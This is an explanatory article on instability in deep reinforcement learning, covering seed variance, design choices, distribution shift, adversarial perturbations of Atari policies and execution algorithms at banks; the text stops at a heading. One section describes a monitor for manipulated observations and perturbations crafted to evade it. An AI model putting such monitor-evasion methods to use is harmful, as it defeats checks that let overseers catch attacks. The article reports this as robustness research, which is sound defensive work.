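# Deep reinforcement learning in finance and pharmaceuticals: why instability matters

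## What deep reinforcement learning is and four ways it can be unstable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The agent tries actions, or works from records of actions that people took, and shifts towards those that led to more reward. In supervised learning, the more common branch, a program instead learns from examples that include the right answer. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in a neural network. Its best-known results are in video games and Go, and researchers have also applied it to trading securities, dosing drugs and designing molecules.

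Papers about the fragility of these systems often cite finance and medicine as the reason for concern, because an unstable program could lose money or harm patients. Whether that reasoning holds depends a good deal on what "unstable" means. The word covers at least four different faults, and a system can have one without the others.

### States, actions, rewards and values

The *state* is the situation the agent is in, and the *action* is what it does next. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient's health as the state and the choice of medication as the action. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step, and moves to a new state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ,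 where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps.

A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. The *value function*, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. An agent with a good Q can simply choose the available action with the highest value, which is called the greedy policy.

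Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the classic way to find Q. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it makes this correction:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the old estimate is 0.50, the reward is 0.20, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 0.60, γ is 0.9 and η is 0.1. The target in the square brackets is 0.20 + 0.54 = 0.74, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward it, to 0.524.

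The 0.20 in that target is real, but the larger part is the agent's own earlier guess. Learning from one's own estimates in this way is called bootstrapping. It is fairly safe when the states are few enough to list in a table. Each exact application of the rule multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and Chen and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a simulator gets as close to the true values as desired, given enough samples. Even then, Q-learning is biased, because the maximum tends to fall on whichever action the agent overrates. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, the larger estimate averages +0.5.

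### What the neural network adds

A table does not work for a market or a hospital patient, because the same combination of prices or vital signs rarely occurs twice. A neural network takes the state as a list of numbers and computes a value for every action, so experience in one state carries over to similar ones. The deep Q-network (DQN) works this way. A second family, the policy gradient methods, trains a network to output the action itself and adjusts the network to favour actions that turned out better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the best known of these methods.

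Much of the instability also starts because what a network learns about one state carries over to others. Changing one entry in a table leaves the rest unchanged, but all states share a network's parameters, so an update meant for some states can affect others. According to *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), in a typical DQN run on Atari games, a single update changes the greedy action in about 10 per cent of all states, most of them unrelated to the data in that update. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how accidental changes in the values then bias the policy, and vice versa.

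Bootstrapping makes this worse. Raising the estimate for one state may also raise the estimate for the next state. The target for the first state includes that second estimate, so the first estimate then goes up again. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook, named the combination of function approximation (here, the network), bootstrapping and off-policy learning the "deadly triad". Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from data that another produced, which is unavoidable when learning from hospital records or other people's trades. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that the three together make training more likely to diverge unless the developer takes special measures.

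DQN comes with two such measures. It trains on random samples of stored experience, and it computes targets from a frozen copy of the network. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) treats training with the frozen copy as two nested loops, where the inner loop fits the network to fixed targets and the outer loop periodically refreshes them. Keeping the targets fixed between refreshes slows the feedback but doesn't remove it.

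*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) collects findings that, over a long training run, many neurons go inactive and the network gradually loses its plasticity, the ability to keep learning. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks with controlled amounts of noise in observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, but in the noisiest and hardest settings the main cause of failure was the older problem of instability in the bootstrapped value updates.

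### Four meanings of instability

In general, instability means that a small or irrelevant change causes a large change in behaviour or results. The four kinds differ in what the initial change is.

| Kind | What changes | Usual causes |
|---|---|---|
| Input sensitivity | What the policy observes, very slightly | Near-ties between actions; steep decision boundaries |
| Run-to-run variation | Only the random seed of the training run | Exploration, bootstrapping, many near-equal optima |
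| Design sensitivity | An equally defensible choice by the developer, such as the reward or the length of a time step | The choice alters the problem, or the path that training takes |
| Environment change | The conditions the policy acts in, compared with those it trained in | Transition probabilities, or other parts of the problem, that depend on time or place |

### Input sensitivity

Suppose a trading agent can hold a share or sell it, and the true value of holding is 1.00 and of selling is 0.98. If the network overestimates selling by 0.03, it values selling at 1.01 and the greedy policy sells. Smaller errors in opposite directions can have the same effect, for example if the network underestimates holding by 0.011 and overestimates selling by 0.011. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that an error of a given size can change the greedy action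 only in states where the gap between the best action and the runner-up is at most twice that size.

The same arithmetic applies to what the policy observes. Suppose that near the current price, the difference between the two estimated values changes by 4 for every unit of input. Then an input change of 0.005 closes the gap of 0.02. The observations at which the two actions have equal estimated values form a decision boundary. Where the network's output changes steeply around that boundary, the policy can make confident and opposite decisions in two situations that no trader or doctor would tell apart. Ordinary measurement noise may push an observation across the boundary. An opponent may also search for a small change that does this, which researchers call an adversarial perturbation.

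A flip of this kind often hardly matters. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that a small gap makes confusion more likely but also makes the resulting loss small. In the invented example, the loss is 0.02. According to *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015), the harm occurs when the gap is about as large as the noise and neither is small.

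A developer who sees two actions with nearly equal values cannot infer that the choice between them is harmless. Small losses can add up over time. With γ = 0.9, a policy that loses 0.02 at every step can lose up to 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 in total. The reward may also leave out a cost, such as the fee for each switch between holding and selling, and then Q leaves it out too. Most seriously, the tie may exist only in the network's estimates. *Taming the Noise* describes how bias spreads from state to state through the updates until an action that is clearly worse looks best.

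### Run-to-run variation

Near-ties also help to explain why two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different policies. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. It fixes the network's initial parameters, the order of the data and the actions the agent takes to explore. Early in training all actions look about equally good, so chance determines which ones the agent tries. Those actions determine the data it sees, which then shape its next choices. Many different policies may earn nearly the same reward in training, and each run settles on one of them, sometimes a bad one.

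In *GzDRL* (2026), five runs with the same seed on a simulated hovering task produced networks with identical parameters. Five runs with different seeds had an average return of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27, or 7 per cent of the average. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable but doesn't show whether it is typical.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) drew the field's attention to the effect of the random seed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained a policy gradient method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference between them was statistically significant (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). At the time, some researchers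 were publishing averages over fewer than five runs, or the best few runs out of several. One split of ten runs on one task can't show how common the problem is, but it showed that comparisons based on such results could be meaningless.

Reporting only the best seed can make a method look better than it is. In an invented example, a developer trains a trading agent with five seeds, and the five policies return 12, 9, 11, −4 and 7 per cent over the test period. The mean return is 7 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 6.4 percentage points, but a report of only the best seed would give 12 per cent. If returns follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A method with this spread and a true average return of zero would therefore have a best seed of about 7.5 per cent on average.

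Reporting the mean with its standard deviation is less misleading, but the range can still exclude bad runs. In the example, 7 plus or minus 6.4 covers 0.6 to 13.4, which leaves out the seed that lost money. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in real data. They ran PPO and another common method, soft actor-critic (SAC), 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. About two thirds of the resulting distributions failed a test for the bell curve, and some had two peaks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed, and all of those runs fell more than one standard deviation from the mean.

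Tanaka and Mahmood instead measure the distance between the 5th and the 95th percentile run, as a share of the possible range of scores. On tasks that all the methods could learn to some degree, it averaged 29 per cent for PPO, 20 for SAC and 12 for TD-MPC, a newer method that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. In their supervised learning experiments it never exceeded 5 per cent. They conclude that variation is still too high for practical use, but the 5 per cent yardstick comes from image classification, and a bank or a hospital might tolerate more variation or much less. Perhaps more tellingly, better average performance brought little improvement in reliability when they compared DQN with Rainbow, its much improved successor. On five Atari games, Rainbow's median score was more than twice as high, but its spread was 14 per cent, against 17 for DQN.

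*What Broke & Why* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning on language models, estimates that it takes about 100 seeds to detect a gain of 2 percentage points and 16 to detect a gain of 5. These figures fit a common rule of thumb that each method needs about 16σ²/δ² runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the difference to detect. By this rule, the invented trading agent would need about 27 seeds to establish an advantage of 5 points over a rival and about 166 to establish an advantage of 2.

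Published research falls well short of that. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, found that 38 of 66 papers discussed neither repeated runs nor variance, and only 22 analysed variance properly. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that comparing average scores from five runs per task on a popular Atari benchmark makes a worthless change look like an improvement more than half the time. Agarwal's group recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of runs before averaging. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it is close to the opposite of what someone about to put money behind one policy needs, because it can hide a bad run. The interquartile mean of the five trading seeds is about 9, which excludes the −4.

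Training with more seeds reduces only some of the noise in an agent's results. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates three sources of noise: the training seed, the particular maps the agent is tested on, and chance within the test itself. More seeds reduce the first, more maps reduce the second, and more test episodes reduce the third. For a trading agent, a "map" is a stretch of market history, and the number of those is limited.

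The problem isn't universal either. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports small seed variance throughout its experiments in offline reinforcement learning, which means learning a policy from recorded decisions without trying new actions. Every seed uses the same recordings, so chance doesn't affect data collection. But the reported variances in success rate average roughly 0.001 to 0.006. Their square roots, roughly 3 to 8 percentage points, are small compared with the differences the paper studies but large compared with a claimed gain of 2 points.

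### Design sensitivity

A developer also makes dozens of choices that no theory settles, and Henderson and colleagues showed that these can greatly affect results. PPO scored about 2,200 on HalfCheetah with a small policy network (two layers of 64 units) and about −1,200 with a larger one (400 and 300 units). Three published implementations of TRPO, run with the same settings, scored about 1,900, 800 and 200 on that task. Even multiplying every reward by a constant had large effects for one method, which failed to learn when the factor was very small. The best policy stays the same, but the scaling matters because it changes the size of the numbers the network has to fit.

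Other choices do alter the problem. Rewarding profit and rewarding risk-adjusted profit are both reasonable, but they have different best policies. The length of a time step also changes how far ahead the agent plans. With γ = 0.99 it looks about 100 steps ahead, which is roughly four days if it decides every hour and nearly seventeen if it decides every four hours. A developer who makes that change without adjusting γ quadruples the planning horizon, perhaps unintentionally. Running more seeds won't reveal any of this, because every run shares the same design.

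### Environment change

The proofs for Q-learning assume that the transition probabilities stay fixed. In a market or a hospital they change over time (written P_t), so there is no longer a single correct Q for the estimates to approach. A frozen policy, whose parameters stay fixed once it is in use, keeps acting as if the old probabilities held. A policy that keeps learning can follow the changes, but the instabilities of training can then occur while it is in use. Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, discuss sudden collapses after long stretches of apparently stable learning, and propose a monitor that slows learning when the prediction errors become erratic. They caused the collapses in their own tests by flipping the sign of the learning signal, so the tests don't show how often collapse happens without such interference.

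Researchers use several overlapping names here, among them distribution shift and non-stationarity. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort them out by asking what changes and when. They count five things that can change. In a hospital, these might look as follows:

- the starting states, if patients now arrive sicker than before
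- the observations, if a laboratory switches to a different test for the same substance
- the execution of the policy, if new hardware computes with less numerical precision and picks different actions
- the transitions, if bacteria become resistant to a drug
- the rewards, if the hospital changes what it counts as a good outcome

The change can happen between training and use, during use, or both. It counts as a change only if the environment's rules are new. Obstacles that shift by one cell at every step under a fixed rule don't qualify, because they are part of the environment the agent trained in. A gap in the data doesn't qualify either. If a policy learned from records steers patients into conditions that the records rarely contain, its estimates there are poor even though nothing in the hospital has changed.

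The taxonomy matters in practice because a claim of robustness covers only the kind of change that somebody tested. Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard algorithms in small grid worlds, and the algorithms' ranking depended on which component the researchers altered. None of the published studies they mapped had tested a change in observations or in the execution of the policy.

### Why the stakes differ from games

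Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that deep reinforcement learning has done best where the agent could practise at length in the target environment or a faithful simulator, and the environment then stayed much the same. Their example is the agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It trained entirely in simulation, where it could crash freely, and then raced with a frozen policy under the same physics. Most uses that involve people lack both conditions. Gazi and colleagues discuss health apps that learn when to send a user a helpful message. Exploration there means sending some badly timed messages, and users who tire of them delete the app, which ends both the learning and the treatment.

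A game also restarts after a mistake, but nobody can take back a dose of a drug, and a large sale may move the price before the trader can buy the shares back. Feedback in a game arrives within seconds or minutes, while a treatment decision may show its effect only weeks later, after many other decisions have made the connection less clear. In the meantime, every update relies more on the network's own estimates and less on real rewards.

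The difference from games that matters most for instability is probably that nobody knows the true value of a policy in finance or medicine. In a game, a developer can train a hundred policies, let each play a thousand rounds and keep the best, so variation between runs wastes little more than computing time. In a hospital, the same test would mean treating patients with all hundred. Developers instead estimate a policy's value from data that other policies produced (off-policy evaluation) or, in finance, run it on past prices (a backtest). If that estimate is itself noisy, the developer with five trading seeds can't tell whether the policy that returned 12 per cent is better than the one that lost 4 per cent or merely suited the test period.

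## Game experiments that cite finance and medicine as their reason

Much of the evidence on input sensitivity comes from video games and simulated robots. The papers that report it often open by discussing banks and hospitals, so readers could easily think the experiments describe existing problems there. In one line of these papers, the citations lead back to a newspaper article about a bank.

### Where the claim comes from

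*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) lists automated trading among the uses of reinforcement learning, next to driving and negotiation. For trading, it cites a July 2017 *Financial Times* report about a JPMorgan robot that executes clients' orders. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) cites the same report and two medical papers. Later papers use stronger wording. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) says that applications such as automatic trading and healthcare decisions "cannot tolerate such a vulnerability". *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) opens by stating, without a source, that deep neural policies have "recently been installed" in settings from biotechnology to automated finance. *A Survey Analyzing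 Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) describes such policies as "currently being deployed" in medical applications.

The finance source is sound but limited. Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017), a trade-press summary of the newspaper report, describes the robot as using deep reinforcement learning and mentions a successful European test. It also reports that the bank limited the robot's trading while it learned and kept it within the bank's usual risk controls, which Atari agents don't have.

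The two medical papers are much further from patients. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Surgical Gesture Segmentation and Classification*, Liu and Jiang (2018) trained an agent to label gestures, such as reaching for the needle, in 39 recordings of robot-assisted suturing by eight people. The labels are meant to help assess and train surgeons. The agent moves through a finished recording in short or long steps and names the gesture in each. It labelled about 81 per cent of the video frames correctly, marginally fewer than the supervised network whose features it used, but it was slightly better at getting the gestures in the right order. A wrong label could give a trainee an unfair mark, but the agent's actions don't change the recording.

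The other paper does concern treatment, specifically radiotherapy for lung cancer. Tseng and colleagues (2018) describe the same work in *The Role of Machine Learning in Knowledge-Based Response-Adapted Radiotherapy*. A deep Q-network chooses a dose of 1 to 5 gray per session for the last third of the treatment. The developers had data from few patients, so they used a second network to generate artificial ones and a third to simulate how patients respond. They then compared the network's choices with 34 decisions that clinicians had already made, and the typical difference was 0.5 gray. The developers graded the clinicians' decisions as 19 good and 15 bad, and the network's as 17 good, 4 bad and 13 "potentially good". They presumably needed the last category because no patient received the network's dose.

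How closely the network matched the clinicians also depended on the reward. With the standard reward, the network generally chose lower doses, and the typical difference was 0.76 gray. The developers got the closer match by giving more weight to controlling the tumour. Robustness researchers cite this paper as a reason to study sensitivity to inputs, but this result shows sensitivity to a design choice.

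The more recent review *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* still rates reinforcement learning as less mature in oncology than other kinds of machine learning, and says its use depends on reliable simulators, careful off-policy evaluation and clinical validation. So the citations support the claim that a bank used deep reinforcement learning, but not that hospitals did, and none of them documents harm from a small change in the input.

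### The most sensitive direction

The experiments don't depend on how well their introductions are sourced. They treat an observation as a list of numbers, so a small change to it has both a size and a direction. In the earlier trading example, the gap between holding and selling shrank by 4 per unit change in the price, so a price change of 0.005 was enough to close it. Suppose the gap also shrinks by 3 per unit change in a second input. Changing the price and the second input together, in the proportion 4 to 3, shrinks the gap by √(4² + 3²) = 5 per unit of distance. A change of length 0.004 in that direction is then enough to close the gap, and a change in any other direction would have to be longer.

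In *Understanding and Diagnosing*, Korkmaz gives a general definition. Let a* be the action with the highest value in state s, and let ŝ = s + εw be the observation after a step of small length ε in direction w. The most sensitive direction is the w that maximises

max Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)

where the maximum runs over all actions a. This is the lead that some other action has gained over the original choice, and it stays at zero for as long as a* remains the best action. In practice, the method converts the values into probabilities and finds the direction in which the probability of a* falls fastest.

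A changed action isn't necessarily worse, and Korkmaz (2022) points out that there is no list of correct actions to check against. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* therefore defines sensitivity by its effect on the total reward. A direction counts as highly sensitive if a small step along it greatly reduces the expected reward while a random step of the same length barely changes it.

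If the gap between two actions depends linearly on n inputs, a step in the worst direction changes it √n times as much as a typical random step of the same length. The input to an Atari policy is a screen of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 numbers, so the ratio for one screen is 84. A change far too small to matter as random noise can therefore flip the action if someone chooses its direction.

### What the Atari experiments measured

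Each state has its own sensitive direction. To summarise these directions, Korkmaz records the gradient gᵢ in each visited state, which gives the direction and strength of the sensitivity, and averages the products gᵢgᵢᵀ into a matrix L(S). The principal direction G is the eigenvector of L(S) with the largest eigenvalue. As in principal component analysis, this is the direction with the greatest average squared overlap with the gradients.

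The feature correlation quotient then compares two sets of states, S and S′, with principal directions G and G′:

Λ(S′, S) = (G′ᵀ L(S) G′) / (Gᵀ L(S) G)

The quotient divides the sensitivity of the states in S along the principal direction of S′ by their sensitivity along their own principal direction. It lies between 0 and 1 because their sensitivity is no higher along any other direction than along their own principal direction. For example, if there are two unrelated inputs, the average squared sensitivity in S might be 9 along the first and 1 along the second. If the principal direction of S′ lies along the second input, the quotient is 1/9, or 0.11. If it lies halfway between the two, the quotient is 5/9, or 0.56.

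Korkmaz trained policies with a version of the deep Q-network on four Atari games and collected states over ten episodes. One comparison set came from a second run without changes, to show how much the quotient falls by chance. Other sets came from runs with altered observations. Some alterations were adversarial perturbations, which an algorithm computes from the policy, and the rest were ordinary image changes such as blurring or a slight rotation.

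| Game | Second unmodified run | Minimal adversarial perturbation | Blurring | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

In Pong, one kind of perturbation lowered the quotient from 0.49 to 0.04, which means that the policy's main sensitive direction in the disturbed run was almost unrelated to the one in normal play. The starting value of 0.49 shows that even two ordinary runs of the same policy agree only moderately. The quotient doesn't measure game score or failure rate. In Freeway, the same kind of perturbation barely changed the sensitive direction, while blurring and rotation changed it a lot.

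*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) reports the effect on game scores. In Pong, where the lowest possible score is −21, policies scored −20.8 under the adversarial perturbation and −21.0 when the screen was either slightly blurred or shifted by one or two pixels. In JamesBond, policies scored 45 with adjusted brightness and contrast, compared with 285 under the adversarial perturbation. Shifting or blurring a picture requires no access to the network. However, the strength of the changes differed between games, with rotations ranging from 1.4 to 5 degrees, so the scores do not show the effects of one standard disturbance. A shift that lasts for the whole game also resembles a badly mounted camera more than momentary noise, which puts it on the border between input sensitivity and environment change.

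### Training against perturbations

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which exposes the policy to perturbations during learning. In the version that Korkmaz studied, the algorithm estimates how far the value of another action could rise above that of the best one if the observation changed within a small permitted range. It then adds this amount to the network's training error. This should push the decision boundary away from the states that the agent visits. The method comes with a certificate for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, a single step on the usual brightness scale.

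In the 2021 paper, Korkmaz still found changes below that limit that altered the action. These changes had broad, smooth patterns rather than the fine-grained ones that worked on normally trained policies. Korkmaz also blanked out one pixel at a time and measured how much value the policy lost through the resulting choice of action. In RoadRunner, the normally trained policy was most sensitive to a part of the screen that the agent can't visit, and adversarial training moved the sensitivity elsewhere. In BankHeist, the sensitivity stayed in much the same place, near the fuel gauge.

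Adversarial training also concentrated the sensitivity. The paper measures this with a ratio that equals √k when k pixels matter equally and the rest don't matter. In Pong the ratio fell from 49.8 to 1.95, equivalent to going from about 2,500 equally important pixels to about four. In the 2024 experiments, Korkmaz found that in RoadRunner and Freeway the sensitivity of adversarially trained policies jumped much more from state to state.

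Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training removes some sensitivities and creates new ones. There is good evidence that sensitivities shift in most of these games, but weaker evidence on whether total sensitivity falls, because a map of sensitive pixels doesn't show how much reward a policy would lose. The 2022 paper reports that adversarially trained policies share sensitive directions with normally trained ones, whereas the 2024 paper describes the two patterns as disjoint. Both can be true, because the 2022 paper tests whether a perturbation carries over from one policy to another and the 2024 paper compares where the main sensitivity lies. If both are true, some of the old weaknesses probably remain alongside the new ones.

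Adversarial training protects a policy only against the kinds of changes used in training. Korkmaz (2023) reports that adversarially trained policies were more vulnerable than normally trained ones to several ordinary image changes. A hospital that expects miscalibrated equipment but no attackers might therefore do worse with an adversarially trained policy.

### Opponents that can only act

Attacks that use computed perturbations require an attacker who knows the policy and can change what it observes in real time. Gleave and colleagues drop the second requirement, and they use trading to explain why. A trader can send orders to an exchange, and these appear in a rival's data, but the trader can't alter anyone else's orders. The researchers therefore asked whether an opponent could confuse a policy just by behaving oddly.

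The researchers tested this with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. They froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it by ordinary reinforcement learning, with less than 3 per cent of the training steps used to train the original policies. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of games, while the new one won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then tended to fall over too.

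Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain why the runner lost to the adversary. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary 99 per cent of the time but did worse against a normal blocker. The adversary was therefore exploiting information that helps the runner in ordinary games.

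Retraining the runner against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent, but the runner lost its skill against normal blockers. Training against both kinds of opponent largely prevented this. After either kind of retraining, the researchers could still train a new adversary that won at least as often as the first. But it had to win differently, by physically tripping the runner, which suggests that retraining had removed at least some of the confusion.

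Gleave and colleagues assume that a policy is frozen after testing because this is normal practice in safety-critical systems. Freezing stops the policy from developing new faults, but it also gives an opponent a fixed target to train against, provided the opponent can play against it often enough. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries for 20 million steps, and an attacker on a real exchange would have to pay for each step.

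### Detecting a manipulated observation

If training can't remove the sensitive directions, a monitor might still detect when someone uses them. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen define a cost J that is low when the policy is confident in its chosen action. They base their monitor on the curvature of J under small changes to the observation.

The argument is that an attacker searches around one observation for a point where the cost of some other action is as low as possible. Suppose the attacker minimises J(s) + D(s), where J is that cost and D is a penalty for moving far from the original observation, and D curves upward by at most c in any direction. At a minimum, the total can't curve downward in any direction, so J can curve downward by at most c there. This limit doesn't apply to an ordinary observation, because training adjusted the network's parameters over many states, not the observation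 itself. Strong downward curvature is therefore a sign that an observation is natural, and its absence is a reason to suspect an attack.

Computing the full curvature for thousands of pixels would take too long, so the monitor takes one small step along a direction derived from the gradient and compares the actual loss with a linear estimate. It raises an alarm if the difference is unusually far from its average in a clean run.

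When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of clean observations, the monitor detected more than 99 per cent of the simplest perturbations in all seven Atari games, and between 71 and 99 per cent of those designed to be as small as possible. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen then designed perturbations to evade the monitor while keeping most of their effect, and the detection rate fell to between 38 and 85 per cent. The monitor may still be useful at those rates.

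The monitor's usefulness outside games depends on how rare attacks are. If one observation in 10,000 is manipulated and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those, it will raise about 110 false alarms for every genuine one. The theory also gives no reason to expect an alarm for an honest mistake, such as a mistyped laboratory value, because nobody produced the error by searching for a minimum.

### How one small error grows

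Most of these experiments disturb every observation. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead disturbed the state once, at the start, and then let the policy run. They used a measure from chaos theory called the maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance apart, the distance changes on average in proportion to e^(λt). The copies converge if λ is negative, and the gap doubles every 0.693/λ steps if λ is positive.

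The experiments covered three common algorithms, each trained with three seeds on seven simulated control tasks. On the simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the algorithms had negative exponents and recovered from the disturbance. On the four tasks with a walking or running robot, all three had positive exponents, meaning that small differences grew. The exponent was zero when the robots received no commands, so the policies caused the divergence. Dreamer V3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, had an exponent of 0.169 when it kept a walker standing. At that rate, a difference doubles about every four steps, and one of 0.0001 would reach 1 in about 55 steps.

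On the simple tasks, Dreamer V3's movements diverged but its rewards did not, since there are many good ways to hold a pole roughly upright. With the walking and running robots, the rewards diverged too. In one example, changing the angle of a walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees substantially changed the total reward.

Their remedy uses Dreamer V3's existing model to imagine three possible futures from each state, and penalises policies under which those futures spread apart. The exponent for standing fell from 0.169 to 0.065, which lengthens the 55 steps to about 140. On most other tasks the improvement was smaller. The exponent stayed positive on six of the seven tasks and rose on one, and the running robot's average reward fell from 738 to 675. Under random observation noise, the penalised policies did better on four of six tasks and about the same on the other two. With three seeds per task,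 some of these differences could be due to chance.

### From pixels to prices and patient records

When two actions have nearly equal scores, a small change in the inputs can switch the policy's choice, and this holds for any inputs, including prices and blood pressures. Korkmaz proves in the 2022 paper that sensitive directions arise even in a policy that scores each action by a weighted sum of its inputs. If an action is a bad choice in many important states, adding a small multiple of that action's weights to the observation raises its score in all of them.

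The damage this does depends partly on the number of inputs. The radiotherapy network had nine, so by the √n rule its worst direction is only three times as effective as a typical random one, compared with 84 times for an Atari screen. Gleave and colleagues found the same tendency in a wrestling game, where their attack was much less effective when the opponent's body had 15 position values than when it had 24, although the two robots also differed in other ways. A trading agent that reads hundreds of prices and order sizes would fall between the radiotherapy network and the Atari policies.

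The likely source of the change also matters. Markets contain opponents with money to gain, and the experiments with simulated robots resemble markets more closely than those with altered pixels do. In a hospital, the more likely cause is a faulty sensor or a typing error, so the most relevant Atari results are those on blurring and brightness, even though they get less attention than the adversarial ones.

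The weakest part of the comparison between games and these fields is perhaps the idea of an imperceptible change. In Atari, two screens that look identical to a person should lead to the same move, so a different move is a fault. Looking identical to a person is not a usable test for prices or patient records. A slightly higher potassium level, for example, may justify a different decision if the patient is near a treatment threshold. Before calling a policy unstable in such a case, researchers have to show that the change in the input is smaller than the measurement error or makes no difference to the patient.

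The chaos results apply only to long series of decisions. When a trading agent acts every second, a gap has time to double repeatedly. The radiotherapy network made one decision per patient, so an input error could produce a wrong dose, but there were no later decisions for it to affect. Insulin dosing is in between, and results from a walking robot can't show whether the body would correct a small error or amplify it.

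Bordne and Biedenkapp's experiments with noise showed that input sensitivity is not always the main problem. A developer could test whether it is a problem for a drug-dosing policy by varying each input within its known measurement error and recording how often the dose changes enough to matter to a doctor.

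## Order execution and hedging at banks

The JPMorgan robot cited in robustness papers is called LOXM. Clients decide which shares to buy or sell, and LOXM is designed to carry out their orders cheaply. Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) offers a similar system, Aiden. JPMorgan has also used neural networks to hedge options, which means offsetting the risk on contracts that the bank has sold. These are among the few live uses in finance that banks have described publicly, and nearly all the information comes from the banks themselves.

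### What an execution algorithm does

Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to buy 10,000 shares when the price is 50.00. If the broker buys them all at once, it uses up the cheapest offers and has to pay more for the rest. If it buys in small pieces over several hours, the price may rise in the meantime for unrelated reasons. If the broker pays 50.06 on average, the fund spends 10,000 × 0.06 = 600 more than the shares cost when it placed the order. Traders call this difference the implementation shortfall. Here it is 0.12 per cent of the 500,000 order, or 12 basis points (hundredths of a per cent). A full calculation also includes fees and the cost of failing to buy some of the shares.

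Exchanges keep a list of waiting offers to buy and sell, called the limit order book. *Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution*, an article from RBC's research arm, RBC Borealis, gives an example in which sellers offer 500 shares at 166.00 and 250 at 166.01. A buyer who wants 1,750 shares and will pay at most 166.01 gets only 750. The order for the other 1,000 waits in the book because all remaining offers are above 166.01. A price limit therefore keeps the buyer from paying more than the limit but can leave the order unfinished.

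Many clients prefer a different benchmark, the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of all trades in the market over the period. If the VWAP in the first example was 50.08, the purchase that cost 12 basis points against the starting price beat the VWAP by 4 basis points. The choice matters for a learning agent because the benchmark determines its reward. When prices rise all day, an agent that has to match the VWAP can buy steadily, while one that has to minimise the shortfall should have bought quickly. Both goals are reasonable, so this is an example of design sensitivity. Clients' preferences also change. According to a survey in Markets Media's *RBC to expand AI based electronic trading platform*, the use of implementation shortfall algorithms rose from 16 per cent in 2018 to 20 per cent in 2020.

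### LOXM and Aiden

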